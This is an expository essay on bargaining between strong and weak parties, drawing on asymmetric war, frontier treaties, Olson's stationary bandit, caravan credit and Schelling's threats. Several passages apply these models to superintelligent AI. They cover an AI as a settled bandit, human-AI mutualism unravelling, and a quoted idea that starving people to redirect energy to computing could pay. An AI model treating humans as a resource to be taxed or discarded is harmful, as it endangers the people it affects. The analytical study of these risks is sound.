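In 1975 the political scientist Andrew Mack tried to explain why large countries lose small wars, using the American defeat in Vietnam as his main example. He argued that the stronger side's survival is never at stake, because the weaker side can't invade it. Its government therefore has to justify every death and every tax rise to people who could live perfectly well with defeat. The weaker side is fighting for its existence, so it will put up with far more. It doesn't have to win any battles if it can keep fighting until its opponent loses the political will to continue.

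In terms of the valley example, c_S is high because the prize is small. Mack's argument implies that a weaker side may be safer because it cannot threaten anything vital. If W could endanger S's homeland, it could impose greater costs, but S would have a much stronger reason to fight to the end.

In 2001, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft published a study of asymmetric wars between 1800 and 1998. He measured strength by multiplying a side's armed forces by its population. He halved the stronger side's score, to allow for its commitments elsewhere, and counted a war as asymmetric if the halved score was still at least five times the other side's. The stronger side won about 71% of these wars, but the weaker side's share of victories rose from 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55% between 1950 and 1998.

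Arreguín-Toft doubted that low stakes could explain this, because leaders of strong states often persuade themselves, as the Athenian envoys on Melos did, that a small war is vital to their reputation or their allies' security. He thought the explanation was strategy. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides fought in the same way, for example army against army, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when they fought differently, as when guerrillas avoided battle with a conventional army.

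These percentages are not estimates of p, because the weakest parties often submit without a war, as Denmark did in 1940, and so never enter the data. The measure of strength also exaggerates the gap, since a side with a little over three times its opponent's troops and population scores ten times as high. It also counts a state's total resources, which may be much greater than those it commits to the war.

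Later researchers have also disputed the explanation. Patricia Sullivan argued in 2007 that outcomes depend heavily on whether the stronger state wants territory or compliance. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson argued in 2009 that mechanised armies do badly against insurgents because their soldiers, who rely on supply lines and travel in armoured vehicles, learn little from the local population. If they are right, some of the equipment counted as part of an army's strength makes it less able to defeat insurgents.

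### Treaties and battles on the American frontier

The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney asked in 1994 why settlers and the US government acquired Native American land by treaty in some periods and by force in others. In their model, as The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* describes it, each side compares the cost of raiding with the cost of trading, so lower fighting costs lead to more raids and lower negotiating costs lead to more deals.

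The costs of buying land and of fighting for it both changed as the frontier moved west. Many eastern nations farmed land with boundaries that their neighbours recognised, so a buyer knew whom to pay and for what. On the Plains, where people followed the bison herds, exclusive claims were harder to establish and enforce, which made land harder to buy. Meanwhile, a large standing army made fighting cheaper for the people who wanted land.

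Anderson and McChesney compared the number of treaties with the number of battles. Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, according to a *New York Times* column quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the army expanded in the Civil War, the number of battles rose sharply and treaties ceased. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* puts the end of the peaceful period slightly earlier, at about 1830.

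The army let settlers shift the cost of a war to taxpayers. Settlers who wanted land had once had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, but now they could lobby Washington to send soldiers. Thomas Jefferson had seen the problem in 1792, when he wrote that a war to gratify "a few intruders" would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth. He preferred to send troops against the intruders.

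Soldiers also had their own interests. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical essay on the same history, quotes Anderson and McChesney's view that a standing army creates professionals "whose personal welfare increases with warfare". General Sherman complained in 1866 that he did not see how the army could "make a decent excuse for an Indian war".

So the relevant c_S is the cost to whoever decides. A war that would leave a country as a whole worse off can still go ahead if the people who want it bear only a small part of the cost. For the same reason, a weaker party may do a lot of damage but gain no leverage if the damage falls on people with no say in the decision.

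The army's total losses were modest for so large a country. In *Military-Indian Conflict*, Wooster counts more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes through the end of the nineteenth century, in which the army acknowledged over 4,000 regular soldiers killed, wounded or missing. That averages fewer than three per engagement, though it leaves out militias and volunteers. The country's non-Native population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to about 38 million by 1870.

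The broad pattern supports the model, but counts of treaties and battles are a crude measure of bargaining. Congress ended treaty-making with Native nations in 1871, partly because the House of Representatives resented the Senate's control over treaties, so the absence of later treaties is weak evidence about the cost of fighting. Accounts also differ on whether the standing army became important with the Mexican War of the 1840s or at the end of the Civil War in 1865. By 1865, battles had outnumbered treaties for decades.

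A more serious problem with counting treaties and battles is that a treaty could be a capitulation, and the count would include it like any other treaty. Around 1830 prospectors found gold on Cherokee land, which was already valuable farmland. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed the Treaty of New Echota, agreeing to move west. The Cherokee Nation rejected the treaty as invalid, but the U.S. Army later marched the Cherokee to what is now Oklahoma.

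The United States had paid about $800 million for Native land by the twentieth century, according to the Independent Institute's essay, so it plainly found something worth buying. But Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, studied the treaty terms and concluded that the government used its military superiority to push prices down. The weaker side's terms can thus get steadily worse for years before the stronger side stops bargaining.

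### When taking costs nothing

In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) model the end of this process, where anyone can take anything from a weaker person, who cannot resist, and the taking uses up no resources. Everyone in the society is ranked by strength, and everybody knows the ranking. The society is in a "jungle equilibrium" when nobody wants something that they could take from a weaker person or pick up unclaimed.

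In a simple example, Ana is stronger than Ben, who is stronger than Cal. There are three houses, one by a lake, one by a mill and one on a hill, and each person can live in only one.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | lake | hill | mill |
| Ben | lake | mill | hill |
| Cal | mill | lake | hill |

Ana takes the lake house. Ben wants it too but can't take it from her, so he takes the mill house. Cal gets the hill house, which he likes least. Who lived where before doesn't matter. Even if Cal built the mill house and had lived there all his life, Ben moves him out.

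The result is nevertheless *efficient* in the economist's sense, because no other arrangement would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Ana has her favourite house, so any change that does not hurt her must leave her where she is. Ben has the better of the two remaining houses, so he must stay too, which leaves Cal the hill house. Piccione and Rubinstein prove the same result for goods that people can divide, under standard assumptions about what people want and how much they can consume.

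Suppose instead that Ana, Ben and Cal had started in the lake, hill and mill houses respectively, and that nobody could take a house without its owner's consent. Ben would still want the mill house, but he would have nothing that Cal preferred to it, so everyone would stay where they were. This arrangement is efficient too, and it differs from the earlier one only in whether Cal can keep the mill house by refusing to give it up.

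In the jungle, Cal's power to impose costs makes no difference, so there is no bargain. Ben can take what Cal has without anything being wasted, so keeping the peace would save nothing for them to share, and Ben has no use for Cal's cooperation. Rubinstein remarks in his closing comments that when everyone knows who is stronger, the stronger can persuade the weaker to hand things over without resistance.

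Cal has a house only because Ana and Ben can each use just one. Piccione and Rubinstein assume a limit to how much anyone can consume, so the weak in their model get what the strong can't use. They acknowledge that without this limit the strongest person would get everything. They defend it as realistic for basic needs, but agree that there is no limit to people's desire for wealth, which also brings status and influence over others.

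Even the efficiency of the outcome depends on the model's assumptions. In *Pareto Efficiency in the Jungle*, Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2014) add initial holdings to the model and find that slightly looser assumptions about preferences and consumption allow other equilibria. Piccione sees another problem when people have to produce what they consume. Suppose Ana can meet all her needs in two ways, one that leaves Ben plenty of materials and one that leaves him very little. She is equally well off either way, so she has no reason to ask which he prefers. If she happens to choose the second, Ben loses a great deal, nobody gains, and he has nothing to offer her to change her choice.

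## What the stronger side cannot simply take

Ben could move into Cal's house without Cal's help, because a house shelters whoever is in it. A mill is different if only Cal knows how to run it. Ben can take the building just as easily, but he gets no flour unless Cal works there. Ben then depends on Cal, even though Cal can't hurt him.

### Seizure and compliance

An army can seize land, gold or grain in a barn, and these are worth about as much to the army as to their former owners. It can't seize next year's harvest, a doctor's judgement or a population's obedience to the law, because these exist only if people keep providing them. Many prizes are a mixture of the two, such as an orchard, which has apples anyone can pick this year but needs pruning every winter.

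In the valley of 100 farms, W got nothing when S was sure to win at no cost, because we assumed the farms would yield as much for S as for W. Suppose instead that only W's farmers understand the irrigation, and that without them S could get only 60 farms' worth of output from the valley. S then gains by leaving W any share worth less than 40 farms' output in return for the farmers' work. If S can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, W may get far less than 40, because S only has to offer enough to keep the farmers working.

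S could also try to frighten the farmers into working for nothing. How well that works depends partly on how easily S can check the work. An overseer can see whether a ditch is a metre deep, but if only the farmers know when to open the sluices, he can't easily tell sabotage from bad luck.

The political scientist Patricia Sullivan, one of Arreguín-Toft's critics, looked for the same difference in wars. Her *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) analysed all 122 wars and military interventions since 1945 in which the United States, the Soviet Union, Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. According to the University of Georgia's *Power play*, she placed the stronger state's aim on a continuum from brute force to coercion, based on how much the aim depended on the target's compliance. She also recorded whether the opponent was a state, a guerrilla force or a terrorist group,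 and whether either side had an ally.

Her model matched the outcome in 80% of the conflicts. It gave the United States a 93% chance of success in the Gulf War of 1991, where the aim was to drive an army out of Kuwait, and the Soviet Union a 7% chance in Afghanistan, where a friendly government could survive only if Afghans accepted it. Both wars had ended long before she made these estimates, so the figures measure how well the model fits past conflicts, not how well it would have predicted either war.

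An article she published the following year compared the two kinds of aim. According to *Patricia L. Sullivan*, the Scholars Strategy Network's profile of her work, interventions with aims that brute force could achieve lasted 15 months on average, and 75% succeeded. Those that depended on the target's compliance lasted 36 months on average, and fewer than half achieved their main political objective. A later study of 126 wars by Sullivan and Michael Koch found a wider gap. According to World Politics Review's *Under the Influence*, the great powers nearly always succeeded in aims such as overthrowing a government or defending an ally, but less than a third of the time when they tried to impose a policy.

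Sullivan's explanation is that strong states can't predict what it will cost to make a target comply, so they enter wars that are longer and more expensive than they expected. But Sullivan's data, like Arreguín-Toft's, leave out the governments that give in without a war, which probably exaggerates the difference.

### Taking less so that there is more to take

A bandit who passes through a village once has no reason to leave anything behind. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) argues that a bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more in the long run by taking only part of each harvest, because people who can keep the rest have a reason to plant. Olson got the idea while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed the people in his territory heavily but also fought off roaming bandits. Most of Feng's subjects apparently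 preferred him to the bandits.

Suppose an untaxed village would harvest 100 sacks, and each percentage point of tax lowers the harvest by one sack because people work less when they keep less of what they grow.

| Tax rate | Harvest | Bandit takes | Village keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 21 | 49 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bandit does best by taking 50%. He stops short of taking everything because the villagers work less when he takes more, even though they never negotiated the rate or threatened him. But they keep only 25 sacks, a quarter of what they could have grown if everyone had left them alone. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

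The bandit will also pay for things that raise the harvest enough, such as a ditch. Since he collects half of any increase, a ditch that costs him one sack has to add at least two. If he also owned a third of the farms, his best tax rate would fall to 25%, because a heavier tax would shrink his own crop too. Olson uses this reasoning to argue that even a selfish ruling majority, whose members earn their living in the economy they tax, will take less than an autocrat.

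The settled bandit restrains himself only if he cares enough about future harvests. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, states the condition exactly while applying the argument to a very powerful AI. In slightly different notation, let X be what the bandit gets each year from taxing. Let G be what he gets this year if he takes everything, and g what he can take in each later year, once the villagers have mostly given up planting. Let δ be what a sack next year is worth to him compared with a sack today, so that δ = 0.9 means he would give up nine sacks now for ten next year. Taxing forever is then worth X/(1 − δ), while taking everything is worth G + δg/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good if

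δ ≥ (G − X) / (G − g).

In the village, X is 25 and G is 50, the whole of a taxed harvest. If the villagers grow only five sacks a year after the bandit has robbed them, g is 5, and taxing is worth at least as much to him as taking everything when δ is at least 25/45, or about 0.56. With a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 250 sacks to him and taking everything is worth 95. With a δ of 0.5, the values are 50 and 55, so he takes everything.

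Even a patient ruler can have a low δ if he may soon lose power. If a rival has an even chance of overthrowing him before the next harvest, his δ can't be above 0.5. Olson points out that a ruler who expects a short reign gains by confiscating any property worth more now than the tax it would bring in during his reign. A ruler with no reason to care about the future behaves like a roving bandit again. Subjects therefore have a selfish reason to want even a greedy king to live long and care about his heirs.

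Savings make the villagers less safe, because future harvests have to be worth more to the bandit than everything he could carry off today. If the villagers also have 200 sacks in a granary, G rises to 250 and the bandit's δ has to be at least 0.92.

The settled bandit must also want what the villagers produce. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats him as something like a profit-maximizer, which poorly describes Stalin or Mao. Olson does allow for rulers who want armies, prestige and more territory, since these cost money and so give a ruler a reason to protect his tax base. The argument is much weaker for a ruler who wants to remake society and will accept a ruined harvest to do it.

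### Somewhere else to go

A family that can't fight its lord may be able to leave him. Suppose it grows 20 sacks a year. A lord across the river takes six sacks from families like this one, and by moving there the family would lose the equivalent of two more each year because of poorer soil and less help from relatives. Its present lord can therefore take up to eight. If he takes nine, the family is better off leaving. The most he can take is what his rival takes plus what the family would lose by moving, and a larger army doesn't raise that limit as long as the family can still cross the river.

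Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which rulers compete by stealing less. Money is easier to move than a farm. Olson notes that capital often leaves dictatorships for stable democracies, even when the dictatorship has little capital and the democracy offers only modest returns.

The protection ends if the two lords agree to return each other's runaways, or if one conquers the other. A lord who is losing tenants has a motive to try either, or to stop people from leaving. The Dutch ethnologist H. J. Nieboer argued that slavery is most likely where land is plentiful, because free people can support themselves there and won't work for someone else cheaply. *Factor markets in Nieboer conditions* (2009), a history of land, labour and credit markets in pre-colonial West Africa, broadly fits his argument. Land was abundant, which discouraged hiring free workers, and the slave market was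 the largest and most widespread of these markets.

So having a good alternative can get workers better terms or get them enslaved, depending on whether the stronger side finds it cheaper to pay them or to guard them. According to Olson, hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond their own food to make guarding them worthwhile. Better farming removed that protection by making captives more productive.

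### Keeping little to steal

Farmers and hunters who could neither fight nor leave sometimes managed to trade with people strong enough to rob them. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, studied how they did it in the interior of west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans of middlemen, typically 70 or 80 people, came from the coast to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for export. The middlemen controlled the supply of guns to the interior, and they could choose which villages to attack and then disappear towards the coast. Most villages were unfortified. Refusing to trade would not have stopped the middlemen, who could return and take what they wanted.

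The villagers could, however, decide how much to keep in stock for when a caravan arrived. In Leeson's model they choose first, and the caravan then decides whether to plunder, trade or stay home. The numbers below are invented, but they follow his ranking of what each option is worth to the caravan after travel costs.

| The caravan's choice | Village has a full store | Village has a bare store |
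|---|---|---|
| Plunder | 90 | 10 |
| Trade on the spot | 60 | 5 |
| Stay at home | 40 | 40 |

If the village fills its store, the caravan comes and robs it. The villagers foresee this and keep only a little more than they need to live on, so the caravan stays at home. The villagers are safe but poorer than they need to be, and both sides lose the gains from trade.

Trading on credit recovers those gains. The caravan hands over cloth, tobacco or alcohol now, and the villagers promise to collect ivory or rubber for it by the time it comes back. The villagers' store is as bare as before, so plunder is still worth only 10. Trade is now worth 60, but the caravan has to wait for it. Staying at home is worth 40. If δ is again the value of a later gain compared with an immediate one, the caravan does better by trading on credit when 60δ is more than 40, so only caravans patient enough to have a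 δ above two thirds will come.

The villagers had a reason to pay their debts because the caravan would return with its guns. One trader, Hassani of Dugumbe, seized ten men and ten goats from a chief who couldn't pay. The same strength that made ordinary trade impossible also made the caravan willing to lend. The caravan could not simply take back the goods it had lent, because the villagers usually consumed them soon after receiving them. A trader who was owed ivory also had reason to keep his debtors alive and to discourage other caravans from robbing them.

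People and livestock are harder to hide than untapped rubber. Suppose a village has enough of them to make plunder worth 50. Caravans with a δ below 50/60, or about 0.83, will now rob it. A caravan with a δ of 0.95 still prefers to trade, which is worth 57 to it, and would pay up to 7 for the chance. Leeson argues that village heads collected such payments as tribute before they allowed trade, and that the tribute helped make up for losses to the more violent caravans. It often took a form that would be no use to the next robber, such as an ox for immediate slaughter or a European watch.

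His evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers. The trader Henrique Dias de Carvalho wrote that anyone who wanted to succeed in the region had to give credit. Paul Pogge, a German traveller, described traders who paid elephant hunters and rubber collectors in advance and waited months or years for the goods. The timing also fits his explanation. The travellers rarely mentioned such credit in the first half of the century, when traders mainly wanted slaves, whom a village could not keep out of reach in this way. Such credit appears often in reports from the second half, after Portugal had banned the slave trade from Angola and then slavery itself, and ivory, rubber and wax had become more important.

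The reports show that credit was common more clearly than they show why. People with little money often ask for payment in advance even when nobody is threatening them. Most of the reports date from the second half of the century, so the lack of evidence about the first half doesn't prove much. *Factor markets in Nieboer conditions* finds that lenders elsewhere in West Africa often took people as security, which made credit itself a way of gaining control over them.

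Even if Leeson is right, a bare store makes trade possible but doesn't guarantee good terms. A caravan without competitors could have offered the villagers barely more than they had without trade. Some villages evidently did better. The explorer Verney Lovett Cameron complained that people in constant contact with the coast had all the cloth they wanted, and either refused to sell or charged more than he could afford.

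### When someone else can supply the same thing

Competition among suppliers works against them when they are the weaker side. A salt merchant earns 100 from each trip over a mountain pass, and nothing if he can't find a guide. A guide can earn 10 by staying at home and mending roofs. If only one person knows the way, she and the merchant have 90 to share, and Nash's equal split gives her 55, which is her 10 plus half of the 90. If five people know the way, the merchant still needs a guide, but he can turn any one of them down. Each would rather go for 50 than stay at home, and then for 40, so they undercut each other until the price is barely above 10.

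Mohseni (2026) proves a general version of this in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. If the stronger side can get what it depends on from any of several identical groups, each group receives only its disagreement payoff, however much the stronger side depends on what they supply. The groups can regain leverage by forming a coalition that controls the whole supply. If the five guides agree that nobody will go for less than 55 and split the extra 45 equally, each gains 9 per trip.

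But a guide who secretly offers to go for 50 gains 40 instead of 9. Five neighbours can probably keep an eye on each other. Olson argues that small groups often cooperate because each member gets a noticeable part of the benefit and can see what the others are doing. Among a million people, each bears the whole burden of their own effort and gets about a millionth of the gain. Olson uses this to explain why rulers can survive for decades while making nearly everyone miserable. A million people who would like to stop working for a ruler face the same problem. He might be ruined if they all stopped, but he can ignore or punish any one of them.

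Control of a supply also helps only those who share that control. The merchant may pay the guides' association well, but the rest of the village will get none of the money unless the guides choose to spend it there or give it away.

### Soybeans and their bacteria

If being needed protects a weak party only because someone stronger plans ahead, it should offer no protection among organisms that can't plan. Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in root swellings called nodules. The rhizobia turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them. Fixing nitrogen takes energy the bacteria could otherwise spend on reproducing. Several strains usually live on the same plant, so a strain that fixed no nitrogen could in principle live off the others. Plants can't consistently keep such strains out.

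In *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, West, Kiers and colleagues used a model to show that a plant benefits from giving fewer resources to bacteria that do less for it. Members of the same group tested the idea in an experiment published in 2003. They surrounded ordinary rhizobia with argon, oxygen and only a trace of nitrogen, which cut the bacteria's nitrogen fixation to an estimated 1% of its normal rate. Other rhizobia of the same strain got normal air, so the groups differed in how much nitrogen they supplied but not in their genes.

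The biologists did this to whole plants, to half of the root system on each of 12 plants, and to single nodules. The idle rhizobia multiplied less in all three experiments, and overall their reproductive success fell by about half. The whole-plant result is the least informative because those plants had no other source of nitrogen and may have been too unhealthy to feed anything. Poor plant health can't explain the other two results, because idle and working nodules were on the same plant.

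The plants seem to have reduced the oxygen supply to the idle nodules, which within 48 hours let less oxygen through and had less of it inside. The biologists also considered whether the rhizobia had run short of nitrogen themselves, but calculated that even 1% of the normal rate of nitrogen fixation would have let the bacteria quadruple their numbers during the ten-day experiment on single nodules.

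A soybean plant therefore treats its bacteria according to what they supply, without foresight or agreement. It does so imperfectly, and strains that fix little or no nitrogen are common in some soils, perhaps because they sometimes share a nodule with productive bacteria and escape the penalty. The experiment also shows that a single supplier gains little by withholding, because the plant has many nodules and gives less to one that stops working.

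Over longer periods, the weaker partner can dwindle or disappear once the stronger one finds another source for what it supplied. Mitochondria, which supply energy in most complex cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Mohseni cites *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that acquired another way to do the work it still needed its mitochondrion for, and then lost the mitochondrion. The number of horses and mules in the United States likewise fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

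A weaker partner that remains useful can last a very long time, but often on the stronger one's terms. Most mitochondrial genes have moved into the host cell's nucleus, where the host controls them. Farmers similarly decide which of their animals breed. Such partners survive because they are needed, but they have no way to get more than their upkeep.

### Substitutes and the cost of upkeep

Suppose a horse does work worth 100 a year to a farmer and costs 70 to feed and stable. He gains 30 by keeping it. Then he finds a tractor that will do the same work for 50 a year. The most the horse can save him is now the 50 he would pay for the tractor, which is less than the horse's upkeep. A substitute can end the arrangement once it costs less than keeping the weaker party, even if it does the job no better.

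Successful bargaining can make the guides lose their leverage sooner, because a higher fee gives the merchant more reason to find a way to do without them. He might cross the mountains 100 times a year, and for 20,000 he could build a road that made guides unnecessary. If guides charge 10 a trip, the road would take 20 years to pay for itself. If their association uses all its leverage and charges 55, it would take less than four.

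Even without a substitute for W, the arrangement can end if the resources that sustain W become more valuable to S in another use. If the horse's pasture could grow vegetables worth 120 a year, the farmer does better to plant them and leave the horse's work undone.

A weaker party can have something to offer a stronger one that is better at everything, as long as the stronger party's time is scarce. A master mason who lays bricks twice as fast as her apprentice still gains by employing him, because his work on plain walls frees her to carve stone, which he can't do. Economists call this comparative advantage. But if the bread that feeds the apprentice could support a second master mason instead, she would lose by feeding him, even though he works as well as he ever did. Noah Smith, an economics writer quoted by Mohseni, makes the same exception to his own argument that people could keep well-paid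 jobs alongside superior AI. If energy can be turned into more computing, he says, it might be more profitable to starve people and use the energy for that.

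## Whether threats and promises are believed

W gains nothing from its leverage unless S believes W will use it. The mountain guides can threaten to stay home, but a merchant who knows they need the money will wait for them to give in. S has a similar problem with its promises. A deal is worth little to W if S can break it next year, and a very strong S can usually do so with little harm to itself.

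### Threats that hurt both sides

Suppose S runs a mine at the foot of W's hills. W can flood the mine by opening a sluice, which would cost S 40 and W 10 in ruined crops. Under Nash's rule, this threat would earn W 15, but only if W were bound to carry it out. Like the villagers who used the detour, W would have good reason not to do so once S had refused, so S refuses.

W might open the sluice anyway out of anger, or because it deals with S every year and wants S to take its threats seriously next time. Schelling's remedy, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was to give up the choice of whether to carry out the threat. W could hand the sluice to a neighbour who would gladly flood the mine and holds off only while S pays. Or it could rig the gate to open by itself unless someone resets it every morning, so that S could not prevent the flood by arresting the villagers.

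When the gate opens automatically, nobody has to decide to open it, so W's loss of 10 no longer weakens the threat. But S has to learn about the arrangement before it commits itself to refusing. An automatic gate can also open by mistake, which is dangerous and weakens the threat, because S has less reason to pay if the mine might flood anyway.

Some threats are too terrible for anyone to carry out on purpose. Schelling imagined two people quarrelling in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, nobody will believe it. But if the first stands up and rocks the boat, which might tip it over, the other may well start rowing. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

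Say a disaster would cost S and W 1,000 each, and they both want land worth 20 to S and 60 to W. Neither would cause the disaster deliberately, but S would run a risk of up to 2% to keep the land, and W would run a risk of up to 6% to get it. If W starts something that has a 3% chance of ending in disaster unless S gives way, S should give way. Threats of this kind favour whoever cares more, which is often the weaker side. They also require W to be able to endanger S, and the Melians could not endanger Athens.

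Visible military preparation seems to make threats more believable. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 cases in which one state threatened force unless another changed something, such as who held a piece of territory. Targets complied in full with 50% of the threats that came with a mobilisation or conspicuous manoeuvres, and with 12.5% of the rest. Part of that gap probably arises because states mobilise when they are serious, and targets may have other ways of telling that they are serious.

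### Disarming the weaker side first

S could block the sluice in a surprise raid instead of waiting to find out whether W is bluffing. If the raid costs 5 and has a 90% chance of success, and W floods the mine whenever the raid fails, S expects to lose 5 plus a tenth of 40, or 9. The option of a raid therefore reduces the most S will pay to avoid a conflict from 40 to 9.

W can protect its threat by building more sluices, each able to flood the mine on its own. If W has ten and S has a 90% chance of finding each one, S will find all ten only about 35% of the time. S then loses about 31 on average from a raid. But this assumes that S's chance of finding one sluice doesn't depend on whether it has found the others. If a single informer knows where all ten are, the extra nine add no protection.

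Hiding the sluices makes them harder to destroy, but it also makes the threat harder to believe. If W shows S a sluice to prove that it exists, S learns where to send the raid. *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan's (2025) overview of bargaining theories of war, describes the same difficulty with battle plans. A state might persuade its opponent to concede by revealing its plans, but it would lose whatever advantage the plans gave it.

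Fear of a raid also gives W a reason to act early, which gives S a reason to raid sooner. In a valley of 100 farms, suppose S wins 95% of the time if it strikes first but only 60% of the time if W does, and each side loses the equivalent of ten farms by fighting. S can expect 85 farms from striking first, and W can expect 30. These add up to 115, so no division of the valley will satisfy both. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) traces this argument to Fearon. When the advantage of striking first is large enough, at least one side cannot credibly promise to hold back.

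S can also choose a way of fighting that keeps its own people out of the other side's reach. Slantchev (2003) argues in *The Power to Hurt* that this is partly why NATO's air strikes succeeded in the Kosovo war of 1999. A ground invasion would have let Yugoslavia kill NATO soldiers, which would have given it bargaining power even if NATO had been certain to win.

### Fighting when both sides know everything

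Slantchev mainly tries to explain why two sides might fight when neither has anything to learn about the other. In Fearon's basic model, war is a single event that ends the bargaining. In Slantchev's model, the two sides take turns making offers until one side accepts. After each refusal, they play what he calls a conflict game, in which each decides whether to attack, and then the side that refused makes the next offer.

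In his model, Slantchev makes fighting as unattractive as he can. Attacking brings losses and no direct gains, both sides like peace best in every round, and both know all the payoffs. If neither attacks, each keeps its existing share for that round.

Suppose the valley yields 100 sacks a year, of which S has 70 and W has 30. In a year of war, S can hold W down to 10 sacks and W can hold S down to 60. If both sides are very patient, and equally so, then under Slantchev's formulas the war can end in a settlement that gives W anywhere from 20 to 35 sacks a year. The lower limit is halfway between W's current 30 sacks and the 10 that S can reduce it to, so W may have to accept a worse settlement if S can hurt it more. The upper limit is W's current 30 sacks plus half of the 10 it can make S lose in a year, so W's power to hurt S raises the best settlement it can hope for.

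Because the range is so wide, the two sides' expectations can lead them into a war. For example, both might expect to fight for two years, with W getting five sacks a year and S getting 55, and then to settle on 28 for W and 72 for S. Both might also expect that whoever breaks off early will have to take its own worst settlement, 20 sacks a year for W or 65 for S.

| Sacks over ten years | W | S |
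|---|---|---|
| Fight for two years, then settle | 234 | 686 |
| Break off at once and take the worst settlement | 200 | 650 |
| Both settle on the final terms at once | 280 | 720 |

Each side does better by fighting than by being the only one to stop, but both would do better still if they agreed at once to the terms they will end up with.

This shows that such a war is possible, but gives little indication of how likely it is. Peace is also an equilibrium of the same game, and Slantchev acknowledges that a theory with so many possible outcomes is hard to test. The expectations that keep the war going also need an explanation. He suggests that each side may fear that an offer to stop will look like weakness, but this brings back the uncertainty he had removed.

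Slantchev's later work with Leventoğlu uses a stricter standard, which rules out any plan that both sides would drop if they could renegotiate and both do better. The two-year war in the example fails this test.

### Imposing costs and bearing them

Slantchev also distinguishes the ability to bear costs from the ability to impose them, which discussions of war often confuse. One side's ability to hurt the other depends both on the other's defences and on the costs of doing the harm. During the Vietnam War, bombing North Vietnam's irrigation works might have hurt Hanoi badly, but American planners ruled it out because President Johnson feared drawing China into the war.

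Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, once told the French that they could kill ten of his men for every one he killed of theirs, and that he would still win. Slantchev thinks the one enemy soldier matters more than the Vietnamese willingness to suffer, which is what people usually take the remark to be about. The Vietnamese could not have driven out an enemy that lost nothing by staying, however willing they were to die.

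Japan relied on the same idea in the summer of 1945, when it still had more than two million men under arms and held its home islands. Its generals no longer expected to win, but hoped to make an invasion so bloody that the United States would offer better terms. In August the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, the Soviet Union declared war, and Japan's army in Manchuria collapsed. Japan surrendered within days.

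Historians still argue about which of these events mattered most. Slantchev emphasises the collapse in Manchuria, because it convinced even the hardliners that their army could not do enough damage. The bombs also weakened the plan, because they allowed the United States to devastate Japanese cities without landing troops for the army to kill.

A beaten side can sometimes trade what little power it has left for concessions. In 1940 the French government could have moved to Algiers and carried on the war from there, which Hitler wanted to avoid. Slantchev argues that this is why Germany promised not to take the French fleet for its own use.

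### Promises from the strong

A threat works only with a believable promise to hold back if the weaker party gives in. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that greater power makes a state's threats more believable and its promises of restraint less so. Powerful states therefore need a reputation for restraint, and so may other powerful agents, including AI systems.

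Muammar Gaddafi agreed to abandon Libya's early nuclear weapons programme after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. In 2011 rebels with NATO's support overthrew and killed him. Debs (2024) points out in a working paper, *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, that Kim Jong Un had good reason to be sceptical when the American national security adviser John Bolton proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018.

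In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) uses this kind of fear to explain why weak states so often defy much stronger ones. If giving way marks W as an easy target, W loses what S demands now plus whatever S will demand later. S could make up for this by asking for less or by offering something in return. Sechser argues that strong states tend to underestimate the damage to W's reputation and so offer too little.

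His main example is Finland. In 1939 Stalin demanded a naval base, several islands and a border change to protect Leningrad from a German attack. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. After more than three months of fighting, Finland gave up more territory than Stalin had demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

The Finns had reason to doubt that Stalin would stop at a few islands. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let Soviet troops in that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer.

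### Why strong states' threats often fail

Sechser's 210 threats seem to support his theory. Targets complied in full with 41% of them, but the stronger challengers did worse.

| Who made the threat | Number of threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A state that outspent its target on its military | 163 | 36% |
| A state that did not | 47 | 60% |
| A nuclear state, against a target without nuclear weapons | 33 | 18% |
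| Any other state | 177 | 46% |

Differences this large would rarely arise by chance, but the threats are not a representative sample of dealings between strong and weak states. A weak state probably threatens a stronger one only when it has a special reason to expect success. Like the data on wars, the list leaves out targets that gave in before anyone made an explicit threat. The table also counts partial compliance as failure, which makes states that ask for a lot look less successful.

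Strong states have good reason to ask for a lot. Sechser's later chapter, *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, shows why with a model in which S doesn't know how much a war would hurt W. Suppose S has a 70% chance of winning the valley of 100 farms. A war would hurt a tough W as much as losing five farms and a soft W as much as losing 20, and S thinks the two are equally likely. A tough W will let S have up to 75 farms to avoid a war, and a soft one will let it have up to 90. S can safely ask for 75, or it can ask for 90 and fight if W refuses.

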